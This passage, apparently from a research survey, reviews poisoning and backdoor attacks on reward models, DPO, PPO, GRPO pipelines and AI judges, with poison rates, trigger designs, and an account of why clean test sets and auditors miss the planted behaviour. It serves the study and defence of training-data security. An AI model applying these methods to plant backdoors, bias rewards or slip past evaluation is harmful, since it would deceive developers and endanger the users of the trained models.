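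They attribute this largely to repetition. The dataset draws on a limited stock of prompts and responses, so many pairs contain the same response or a near copy. In the margin formula, the attacker needs to change $q$ for only one response, and a few dozen flips can cover most of the comparisons it appears in. Results from other kinds of data support this. Flipping 1 per cent of the labels on Amazon product reviews gave 60 to 70 per cent success, while flipping 10 per cent in two of three simulated robot tasks gave only a little over 50 per cent. The language model result comes from a single run because it required so much computing, and the 0.3 per cent figure probably won't apply to datasets with little repetition.

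### When the attacker writes the pairs

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds entirely new preference pairs, as a dataset uploader can, and uses no trigger. The attacker wants the reward model to favour any answer that mentions a chosen name in a chosen tone, positive or negative. The researchers tested six names, including those of a soft drink, an oil company and a vaccine maker.

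Google's language model PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned answers to resemble the ones annotators had preferred, but to include the target name. Some of the added pairs ranked a poisoned answer above one rejected in the original data. Others trained the reward model to give lower scores to answers that mentioned the name in the wrong tone. The attacker added 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (a rate of 4.6 per cent) and 3,500 to Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes (a rate of 1 per cent). The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, which has 3 billion parameters.

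The most informative test compared a poisoned answer with the answer people had originally preferred, a pairing that never appeared in training. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model chose the poisoned answer in 22 per cent of cases, and the poisoned model chose it in 88 per cent. On the Reddit data, the increase was smaller, from 65 to 90 per cent. The clean model already favoured the poisoned answers there, presumably because PaLM 2 writes more polished replies than the average Reddit user, so much of the 90 per cent is not due to the attack. On both datasets, the poisoned model's accuracy on the original pairs was within 0.1 points of the clean model's.

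Few honest preference pairs mention any given company, so little in the data contradicts a false preference for mentioning it. The attacker gets the advantage of a rare trigger without having to hide a strange word in the data. But users of the finished model may notice that it keeps mentioning the same company.

### When every label is correct

All of these attacks leave at least some pairs that a careful reader could dispute. With images, an attacker can avoid leaving any such pairs, because a person and a neural network may respond to different features of the same picture.

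Duan, Yao and colleagues demonstrated this on text-to-image models in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), with an attack called BadReward. Image reward models often rely on a public, frozen encoder such as CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and learn their preferences from those numbers. The attacker alters a good picture so slightly that it looks the same to people, but the encoder represents it as close to a concept the attacker chose. The attacker then submits it alongside a plainly worse picture. An honest annotator picks the better one, and the reward model learns to favour the attacker's concept when a certain subject appears in the prompt.

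In this scenario the attacker doesn't change any labels, but needs a copy of the encoder and must know how the reward model is built. In a second scenario the attacker controls the labels and needs neither. The success rate reached 96.88 per cent, measured on pictures from the trained image generators SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Duan and colleagues point out that control questions with known answers, a common way to catch careless annotators, would not expose the attack, since the annotators are answering correctly. They assumed the attacker had access to the crowdsourcing platform, and didn't test whether an AI judge would also prefer the altered picture.

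Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. The prompts, responses and labels are genuine, and the attacker changes only the pixels, too faintly for people to see. The attacker picks the changes so that learning from the correct label also moves the model towards a wrong answer on other, unaltered images. In one task, the goal was to make the model mistake one US president for another. Jian and Yang report success rates of up to 98 per cent with 2 per cent of the data poisoned. The developer uses DPO, so there is no reward model to examine. The attacker needs the weights of the developer's starting model, which are public if it is an open-weight model.

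Neither method transfers directly to text, because swapping a word leaves a visible trace, while a pixel can change imperceptibly. As more developers train on images, though, checking that labels are correct will protect a smaller part of their data.

### Triggers that ordinary users set off

A backdoor triggered by a secret string is useful mainly to someone who knows the string. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that ordinary people could activate by accident. It is triggered when a request for help with violence is written in an angry tone. The attacker adds angry sentences to violent prompts in the preference data and flips the labels so that the harmful answer is marked as preferred. The developer then trains the policy with SFT and DPO.

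The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry passages, varying the setting, dialect and intensity to cover many kinds of anger. They held out 560 of these to test whether the backdoor responded to anger in general or only to its training sentences. It worked markedly better on unseen passages than backdoors built from fixed phrases.

The margin formula suggests that a trigger this broad is harder to plant. Safety datasets already contain angry and violent prompts with honest labels, and a wider trigger covers more of those pairs. An attacker would then need either more poisoned pairs or a trigger that the model can still distinguish from ordinary anger. DPO may also weaken the effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attack on HH-RLHF that used a whole subject, artificial intelligence, as its trigger. With 10 per cent of the pairs poisoned, the models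 learned the planted preference, but it carried over only partly to the text they generated.

The success figures below measure different things and shouldn't be ranked against one another.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Model trained | Poison rate and main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B reward models | 0.5%: accuracy on triggered prompts falls from about 75% to 44% |
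| Wang and colleagues | Labels, chosen with a view of the whole dataset | LLaMA-7B reward model | 5%: longer answer scores higher in 50.2% of pairs, up from 41.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels on pairs that resemble a target response | LLaMA-7B reward model | 0.3%: 100% success in raising or lowering the target |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole new pairs | FLAN-T5 XL reward model | 4.6%: poisoned answer beats the original favourite in 88% of cases, up from 22%; 1%: 90%, up from 65% |
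| Duan and colleagues | Images and prompts, with honest labels | SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Up to 96.88% success in the generated pictures |
| Jian and Yang | Pixels only, with honest labels | Vision-language models trained with DPO | 2%: up to 98% success |
| Dutta and colleagues | Prompts and labels | Language models trained with SFT and DPO | Works on angry passages absent from training, better than fixed phrases do |

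### Why a clean test set misses the damage

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs. That figure is an average over the test set. If a share $s$ of the test pairs contains the trigger, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-s)\,a_{\text{ordinary}} + s\,a_{\text{triggered}}$$

A rare trigger appears in none of the test pairs, so the damage doesn't affect the average score. Even if a few test pairs contained the trigger, their effect would be hard to notice. Rando and Tramèr's most heavily poisoned 7B model scored 74.1 per cent on ordinary prompts and 27.2 per cent on triggered ones, so the trigger would have to appear in more than 4 per cent of the test pairs to lower the average by two points. With 2,200 test pairs, chance alone moves the average by about a point either way.

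A common trigger lowers average accuracy only slightly. If a fifth of the test questions opened with the trigger word that Wang and colleagues used, overall safety accuracy would fall from 70.0 to about 68.1 per cent, even though accuracy on those questions drops by nearly 11 points. A developer who broke the results down by the first word of each question would see the drop immediately, but would need a reason to break them down that way.

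Low scores are also common among reward models. The clean models in these experiments agreed with the human labels on only 70 to 77 per cent of pairs, partly because people disagree with one another. Wu and colleagues argue that even a loss of more than 10 points therefore does not necessarily discredit a dataset, since the developer can blame disagreement among annotators. The poisoned models rarely lost close to that much, and Rando and Tramèr's 7B models all scored slightly higher on ordinary prompts after poisoning than before.

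Test accuracy can also miss attacks that don't use a trigger, but for a different reason. It measures how often the reward model agrees with the labels on the test pairs, and few of those pairs may involve the attacker's goal. For example, few of the original HH-RLHF comparisons depend on whether an answer praises a soft drink, so a reward model can learn to strongly reward or penalize such praise and still rank nearly all of the test pairs as before.

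Testing on deliberately altered inputs reveals more, but the results are harder to interpret. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes how rewording two responses without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's ranking, even when no one has tampered with the training data. Such a reversal is a real weakness, but it doesn't necessarily mean that someone poisoned the training data.

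The test set may also come from the same supplier as the training data. Suppose an uploader poisons 10 per cent of a dataset and then splits it at random into training and test portions. A tenth of the test labels are false, and a backdoored reward model agrees with most of them. By Rando and Tramèr's figures for the 7B models, the backdoored model would score about 74 per cent on this test and a clean one about 68 per cent, so a developer who picked the higher score would choose the backdoored model.

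## How a corrupted reward changes the trained language model

A developer who picked the backdoored reward model would still have to train a policy with it, and that step can remove much of the corruption. Rando and Tramèr needed 212 poisoned pairs to make reward models unreliable on prompts containing the trigger, but about ten times as many to get the backdoor into a policy trained with PPO. Reported results for DPO vary, from a clear effect with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned to a weak one with 10 per cent.

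### From a false score to a changed policy

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. Suppose a reward model scores harmful answers above refusals whenever the trigger is present. This has no effect until a training prompt contains the trigger and the policy happens to answer it harmfully. If $n$ training prompts contain the trigger, and the policy initially complies with a fraction $p$ of them, one pass through the prompts produces about $np$ responses that receive the false reward.

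Rando and Tramèr's dataset has about 42,500 pairs, so a poison rate of 0.5 per cent gives 212 triggered prompts and 5 per cent gives about 2,100. If, for illustration, the policy complied with one in a hundred of these prompts, it would write about two harmful answers at the lower poison rate and 21 at the higher. The outcome depends heavily on the compliance rate. A model with thorough refusal training might comply with only one in ten thousand, and then even 2,100 prompts would probably produce no harmful answer for PPO to reward.

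The KL penalty is another obstacle. A score advantage of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, so a response with probability $p$ under the SFT model reaches even odds only if

$$\Delta r = \beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Sanderson and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 in their PPO runs. At that setting, a harmful answer that the SFT model gives once in a thousand times must score about 2.1 higher than the alternatives for the optimal policy to give it half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score about 0.7 higher would be enough.

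A lightly poisoned reward model may not produce gaps that large. Rando and Tramèr found that their reward models misranked triggered pairs by wider margins as the poison rate rose. More poison therefore helps the attacker both by widening these margins and by putting the trigger into more of the PPO prompts.

### Results with PPO

For the full pipeline, Rando and Tramèr trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter policies against poisoned 7B reward models. They collected responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger from the prompts and scored the responses with a clean reward model, so any difference in score came from the responses alone.

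The backdoor appeared at a poison rate of 5 per cent and was stronger at 10 per cent. The larger policy was no more resistant than the smaller one. Scores on ordinary prompts remained good throughout. The backdoor also worked on harmful topics absent from the training data. It did not generalise to such topics when the researchers trained models on the same poisoned data with SFT alone, so they attribute the generalisation to PPO.

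The attack can work with less than 5 per cent of the data poisoned. At 3 per cent, it failed after one pass of PPO but worked after two, though less well than at 5 per cent. It also worked at 3 per cent when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but then it had limited effect on other topics. The attack depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO. If the developer used fresh prompts and the trigger was rare, $n$ would normally be zero.

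Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned examples in their SFT data. They call this a simplification and say the attack works without it. Later experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, described below, give some reason to doubt that this holds for other models.

### Results with best-of-N

Best-of-N training is a simpler alternative to PPO. The policy generates $N$ responses to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the response that the reward model scores highest. Baumgärtner and colleagues used this method to test whether their false preference for naming a company or group would reach the policy. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL and repeated the whole cycle three times.

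The method can amplify a rare habit very quickly. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses contains the planted content, the chance that at least one of 32 does is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

This is 15 per cent for $p = 0.5$ per cent and 82 per cent for $p = 5.3$ per cent. If a reward model always picked the planted content, content that appeared in 5 per cent of the language model's outputs would appear in four fifths of the next round's training examples.

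The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, which covered six names, two tones and two datasets. It counted as a success if the share of answers with the planted content trended upward and was at least 10 per cent after three rounds. It succeeded whenever the SFT model already mentioned the target in the desired tone in more than 5.3 per cent of its responses. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, the policy ended up praising the target in at least 95 per cent of its answers, whatever the question, which would be hard to hide.

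The attack also required a thoroughly corrupted reward model. With one exception, it succeeded only when the reward model preferred the poisoned answer to the original favourite at least 82.8 per cent of the time.

Here too, the attacker had poisoned the SFT data, which raised $p$ before reinforcement learning began. To see how much the poisoned reward model contributed, the researchers used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned policy's responses. The clean model selected few planted answers until they made up most of the policy's responses. The researchers therefore suggest getting SFT data and reward model data from different sources. They did not train a policy on the clean model's selections, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

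### Results with DPO

In DPO, the attacker's preferred response is already in the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate it by chance. Training raises its probability relative to the alternative even if the policy would never have written it.

DPO should therefore be easier to poison than PPO, and *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data produced harmful behaviour with DPO, compared with at least 4 per cent for PPO. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with the same harmlessness data and the same kind of attack as Rando and Tramèr.

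The comparison is less clear than it looks, because the 0.5 per cent attacker chose which pairs to poison and the PPO attacker mostly picked them at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on clean data, then poisoned the pairs that this model ranked most confidently. Flipped labels on such pairs produce the largest corrections. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's responses to triggered prompts from 1 to 5:

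| Poison rate | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Chosen pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Chosen pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed 4 to 5 per cent of the data to be poisoned, about the same as PPO. The 0.5 per cent attack had barely any effect after two epochs (passes through the data) and matched the random attack only after five. On this evidence, the attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as the choice between DPO and PPO.

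That knowledge is hard for an outsider to get. The most useful pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, which shared only 22 per cent of their top 0.5 per cent with each other. A dataset uploader who doesn't know which model a downloader will train would lose much of the advantage. Without a trigger, even an attacker who chose labels carefully had to flip a quarter of all labels to match the effect of flipping half of them at random.

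Later experiments found that the result varies widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same DPO attacks on 21 models and left the SFT data clean. In one attack, they poisoned 3 per cent of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular company, politician or issue. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B.

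Model size did not explain the differences. The average effect rose from 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to 78 in the largest, but fell from 67 points in Llama-2-7B to 12 in Llama-2-13B. A low figure also does not prove that a model is safe. For one company name, the effect in Llama-3-8B was only 6 points when the trigger was an everyday sentence, but more than 90 when it was a phrase that looked out of place. When the trigger was a statement of the current year, the backdoor also responded to later years that were not in the training data.

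The other attack swapped labels in 5 per cent of UltraFeedback to make a model less helpful, truthful, honest or likely to follow instructions when the trigger was present. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 per cent, depending on the model, while honesty fell by no more than 12 per cent. Fu and colleagues measured these effects with ArmoRM, the reward model whose scores shaped part of Skywork's data. In a similar test, replacing DPO with IPO, a related algorithm, reduced the average effect from 30 to 23 points.

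*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports some of the weakest results for attacks on DPO. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence. With 10 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned, Pythia-2.8B spoke negatively about AI on 30 per cent of new prompts and Qwen2.5-7B on 7 per cent, up from 1 per cent each. SFT attacks in the same paper succeeded at least 82 per cent of the time.

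Both models had nevertheless learned the preference. Before DPO, Qwen gave the attacker's preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 1.3 per cent of the poisoned pairs. After DPO, it did so in 99.6 per cent. DPO's loss depends only on how the two probabilities have changed relative to each other, so training can reduce it by making the rejected response much less likely while the preferred one remains rare. This may matter less when the rejected response is a refusal, because a model that stops refusing has few options besides complying, whereas a model that stops giving one neutral answer about AI can still give many others. The experiment did not test this explanation, and each setting had only one run.

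### Theoretical results

The mathematical work on preference poisoning uses a much simpler learner than a real language model. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the logarithm of each response's probability is too, up to a normalising constant. It also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training process and can add invented preference pairs. Under these assumptions, it gives bounds on how many pairs the attacker needs to add to bring the policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of a chosen target.

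Their comparison contradicts the usual view that DPO is easier to attack. The further the target is from the reference model, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack, compared with RLHF. However, their RLHF learner always finds the best policy for its reward, without first having to produce a harmful response by chance, so the analysis leaves out the obstacle that appears to protect PPO in practice. Their DPO loss also includes a term that pulls the parameters back towards the reference, which the DPO loss given earlier lacks.

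Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can only flip existing labels. They use the same simple type of policy, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\Delta\psi$ for the difference in features between the two responses. Let $o$ be $+1$ if the label favours the first response and $-1$ if it favours the second. With $z = \beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(oz)$, and its gradient is

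$$-o\beta\,\Delta\psi\,\sigma(-oz)$$

Flipping the label changes the sign of $o$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

$$o\beta\,\Delta\psi\,[\sigma(oz)+\sigma(-oz)] = o\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

because the two sigmoids always add up to 1. Each flip therefore pushes the model by a fixed amount in a fixed direction throughout training. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose pushes add up to the right total.

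That total is minus $g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target. Since no single push can be longer than $2\beta$, the number of flips $k$ must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept. The clean loss is a sum over pairs. If the developer doubles the dataset with similar honest pairs that oppose the target, $g^\dagger$ roughly doubles and so does the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues also read Nika and colleagues' bounds as requiring a number of added pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. In both cases the attacker needs a certain percentage of the data.

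As with reward models, a rare trigger weakens that protection, because honest pairs that lack the trigger add little to $g^\dagger$, however many there are. The bound is also only a minimum, since flipping the existing pairs may not push in the right directions. Deciding whether a successful set of flips exists is computationally hard in general.

In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, a lower $\beta$ made models more vulnerable because it let them move further from the reference. This is compatible with the formula, where each flip pushes less at a lower $\beta$, because $g^\dagger$ also depends on $\beta$. In a real neural network, the effect of a flip also changes during training, so neither analysis can give a safe poison rate.

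### Poison in both SFT and preference data

Several of the experiments above poisoned both the SFT data and the preferences without separating their effects. Sanderson and colleagues varied the two independently. They trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) with SFT and then with DPO or PPO on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. The poisoned data was again meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

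After SFT alone, poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples gave an attack success rate above 90 per cent. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then reduced the rate to near zero in all four models. A developer who tested the finished model, even with the right trigger, would have concluded that the attack had failed.

The outcome changed when the preference data was poisoned too. These results are for DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, and the counts assume that the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 preference pairs.

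| Poisoned refusal examples in SFT | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (851) | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (425) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat 1.5 per cent as a fixed budget and conclude that splitting it between the stages works better than using it all on DPO. But the percentages refer to different datasets. The split attack used about 447 examples, 30 per cent fewer than the DPO-only attack's 638. On the smallest model, it still succeeded on 18 more of the 250 test prompts. It also took hold earlier in training.

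The table also shows that 2 per cent of pairs, chosen at random, gave complete success after a single epoch, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 4 to 5 per cent with random selection. One possible reason is that Sanderson and colleagues updated all of the model's weights during DPO, while Pathmanathan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

With PPO, poisoning only the SFT data or only the preference data did not work. On Llama-3 8B, poisoning 5 per cent of the preference pairs made triggered responses more harmful only if the SFT data was also poisoned, and about 22 poisoned SFT examples were enough. This would make sense if the policy has to produce a harmful answer before PPO can reinforce it. The poisoned SFT examples would supply those first answers, and the poisoned reward model would keep PPO from training them away.

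Sanderson and colleagues' result also conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's statement that their PPO attack doesn't need poisoned SFT data. Different starting models may explain the conflict, though no one has tested this directly. Sanderson and colleagues included 4,500 refusal examples in their SFT data, which probably made harmful answers very rare, while Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF.

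Qwen3 1.7B resisted the PPO attack completely, even with 10 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to retain the SFT backdoor through PPO. The same model was fully vulnerable to DPO poisoning, so small models are not safe in general, and one model of that size can't establish a threshold. (The paper's chart of combined SFT and PPO poisoning also bears the name of this model, although it shows successful attacks. The separate results for Llama-3 8B are better evidence.)

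The combinations that worked relied on one attacker using the same trigger in both stages. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers with different triggers on Llama-3 8B. With DPO, the average score given by a clean reward model fell from 1.14 to −5.23 with the preference attacker's trigger, but only to 0.44 with the SFT attacker's. With PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had almost none. Two suppliers who tamper with the data independently are therefore much less dangerous than one attacker with access to both stages.

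In a final test, the researchers ran SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence. Clean DPO data suppressed the SFT backdoor so well that a poisoned reward model could not revive it during PPO, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived. Sanderson and colleagues describe clean preference training as deactivating a backdoor without removing it, but this result suggests that a clean DPO stage can leave too little of the backdoor for a later attacker to revive.

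### Training with verifiable rewards

A developer could try to avoid poisoned preferences by not training on preferences at all. In their experiments, Sanderson and colleagues excluded group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in training reasoning models, because they assume that it uses rule-based rewards.

Their argument about poisoned labels holds for such rewards, but GRPO itself offers no protection. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

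$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The formula works with any numerical score. If the developer takes $r_i$ from a learned reward model or a judge, as they might for tasks without a checkable answer, poisoned preferences can affect the policy again.

Even a correct verifier doesn't stop an attacker who can tamper with the training prompts. Guo and colleagues added about 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or coding problems. The poisoned prompts combined ordinary problems with harmful requests so that the model lost its reward if it refused. The verifier checked the answers to the problems correctly but ignored the rest of the response.

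After training on the poisoned maths set, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 67 per cent of requests containing the trigger, compared with 16 per cent for a model trained on the clean problems. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 76 and 11 per cent. The attack worked on all five models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, and barely changed their scores on the intended tasks. Guo and colleagues also report that the backdoor carried over to other kinds of unsafe request.

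The formula for $A_i$ helps explain why so few examples can be enough. Suppose the policy generates eight responses and only one receives the reward of 1. Its advantage is 2.65, while each of the others gets −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. A planted behaviour can therefore be learned even if it appears only occasionally. It must appear at least once in a group, however, because if none of the eight responses succeeds, all rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group.

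An attacker can exploit this without touching the reinforcement learning data. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed this on Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data so that the models would sometimes send a user's question to an outside service the attacker controlled. After SFT, the models did this at most 0.2 per cent of the time.

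The researchers then trained both models with GRPO on clean problems with an unmodified reward. The outside service returned good answers, so responses that used it earned higher rewards than the models' own attempts. Use of the service rose to between 40 and 98 per cent on the training problems and to between 13 and 30 per cent on new ones. In one run, Qwen never called the service during the first 144 training steps, so a check in that period would have found nothing, but by step 300 it called the service almost every time.

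Clean training had the opposite effect in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments because their reward favoured refusals, which worked against the backdoor. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor helped the model earn its reward. Whether a later clean stage weakens or strengthens planted behaviour therefore depends on how the reward scores that behaviour. A verifier that checks only the final answer will reward a correct one regardless of how the model produced it.

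The same GRPO training failed to bring out the behaviour when Lai and colleagues poisoned only 2 per cent of the SFT data and used no trigger. With a trigger, fewer poisoned examples were enough, and the behaviour stayed rare on prompts that lacked it. The attacker also needs the training environment to allow outside connections, and has to keep the service running.

In another test, the service added a product recommendation to its answers. Qwen began to recommend that brand on its own, and its mentions of the brand rose from 7 to 68 per cent on questions about the product category. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, so it did not pick up the preference, but it kept sending questions to the service. When an AI auditor checked a sample of transcripts for calls to the service, nearly all of its warnings were false alarms.

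## Tampered and flawed scoring models: reward models and AI judges

In the attacks described so far, an attacker tampered with training data and the developer then trained on it. Many developers instead download a finished reward model or pay for a hosted judge, and never see the examples it was trained on.

### What a publisher can do that an annotator cannot

A malicious annotator's false labels compete with honest ones, which may outnumber them, but a malicious publisher of a reward model can leave out the honest pairs or count every poisoned pair a hundred times. The poison rate measures how much of someone else's dataset an attacker needs to corrupt, so it is of little use when the attacker is the publisher.

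The publisher also knows the base model and can choose the pairs that affect it most. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO experiments, that knowledge greatly reduced the amount of poisoned data needed. The publisher can test a backdoor before release, retrain if it fails, and edit the weights directly. Public benchmarks don't prevent this, because the publisher can run them privately and release only the best-scoring version, or train on the test questions. Even without such tuning, Rando and Tramèr's backdoored reward models did about as well as clean models on ordinary prompts.

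Nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines all this in a backdoored reward model that ranks near the top of a leaderboard. Each part has worked separately, but it is uncertain how hard they would be to combine.

The main handicap for the publisher of a tampered scoring model is not knowing the policy or the prompts the policy will train on. Those prompts would almost never contain a rare string, so the publisher would do better to target a common topic, a company name, or a response feature that many policies already produce occasionally.

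### A hostile training service

Some developers have good data but train on another company's platform. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a platform that tampers with the data after the customer uploads it. A classifier hidden in the platform looks for preference pairs on the attacker's chosen topic. If it finds any, the platform flips some of their labels, trains the reward model on the altered data, and uses that model to train the policy. The customer's own copy of the dataset is unchanged, and the platform doesn't alter the data of customers with other tasks.

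In the experiment, the customer wanted to reduce hate speech. The classifier marked a quarter of the dataset's 6,192 HH-RLHF pairs as containing hate speech. The researchers trained two small reward models, based on DistilBERT and GPT-2. Flipping all of the marked pairs lowered test accuracy from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent for DistilBERT and from 66.7 to 63.4 per cent for GPT-2. Flipping a quarter of them, about 390 pairs, lowered accuracy by only 2.1 and 1.0 percentage points. A customer who saw 65.6 per cent for GPT-2 would have no reason to complain and would not have the clean model's 66.7 per cent for comparison.

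They then trained three GPT-2 policies with PPO and scored the outputs with a clean reward model. The scores shifted even when the platform had flipped only a quarter of the marked pairs. The scores usually fell, but the largest policy behaved somewhat differently.

Entezami and Naseh also report that the poisoned reward models gave higher scores overall to a test set rich in hate speech. This is weaker evidence of harm, because the scores of two separately trained reward models can differ by a constant. All of the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and people did not rate the outputs. The experiment shows that the attack is feasible, but provides little evidence of how a large model would respond.

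### Backdoored judges

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the closest published equivalent to a malicious publisher's judge. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, to score answers from 1 to 5, and trained a Llama-3-8B model to include a trigger in every answer. The attacker wanted the judge to give the Llama model top marks, even though that model's answers to the 80 test questions were poor, averaging about 1.6 when scored by GPT-4o-mini.

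The researchers compared three levels of access to the judge's training data. The lowest represents someone who posts text on the web and hopes that the judge's developer will collect it. The middle level represents a malicious annotator, and the highest represents poisoned weights that a user downloads. These are the results with a rare word as the trigger and 10 per cent of the data poisoned:

| Access | What the attacker chooses | Average mark, before and after | Share of top marks, before and after | Average mark after merging |
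|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Text | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.25% | 2.38 |
| Partial | Text and marks | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25% | 1.60 |
| Full | Text, marks and which examples to alter | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 1.62 |

With full access, poisoning 1 per cent of the data still produced an average mark of 4.6 and top marks for 81 per cent of the answers. The attack also worked on judges built from Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which gave top marks to 90 and 79 per cent of the answers respectively. But more access did not always help. When the trigger was a writing style, the partial attack produced top marks for 85 per cent of the answers and the full attack for 62.5 per cent.

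The backdoor was harder to hide in a judge that compares two answers. When the attacker had full access, the judge chose the attacker's answer 95 per cent of the time, up from 22.5 per cent, but its agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 79 to 54 per cent. A buyer who tested the judge would probably notice the drop. The judge that scored single answers agreed with GPT-4o-mini slightly more often after the attack than before, though less than half the time in both cases.

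Tong and colleagues tampered only through training data, even in the setting that represents poisoned weights, so a publisher who also edited the weights might tamper more effectively. They measured the judge's marks but did not train a policy with the judge. If a developer used the marks directly as rewards, the KL formula implies that a gain of 3.4 at $\beta = 0.3$ would multiply the odds of a triggered answer in the optimal policy by $e^{3.4/0.3}$, or about 80,000. The policy would still have to produce the trigger during reinforcement learning first, which is unlikely for a rare word but quite likely for an ordinary writing style.

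The best defence was model merging, which here meant averaging the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, one to mark single answers and the other to compare pairs. In the full-access case, merging cut the share of top marks from 93.8 per cent to zero and raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini from 45 to 54 per cent. The share of top marks was 6.25 per cent after further training on clean data and 75 per cent after adding worked examples to the judge's prompt.

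Both judges were poisoned, so the usual explanation, that merging dilutes a backdoor with clean weights, can't fully account for these results. Merging takes very little computing, but the buyer needs a second judge from the same base model. A publisher who expected buyers to merge might also design a backdoor to survive it, which these results don't cover.

### Judges that are easy to fool without tampering

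A judge that nobody has tampered with can also reward bad responses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's answers with reference answers and rewarded each match. The policy stopped solving the problems and wrote responses of fewer than 30 tokens, typically a stock phrase that introduced a solution without giving one. The judge kept marking these responses as correct.

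They then tested ten near-empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. On one general-knowledge benchmark, Llama-3-70B accepted 66 per cent on average and Qwen2.5-72B 51 per cent. GPT-4o accepted 10 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted less than 1 per cent. Specialised judges were usually better, but one accepted a blank space as the answer to two thirds of the problems in a maths benchmark. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones. Asking a judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt did.

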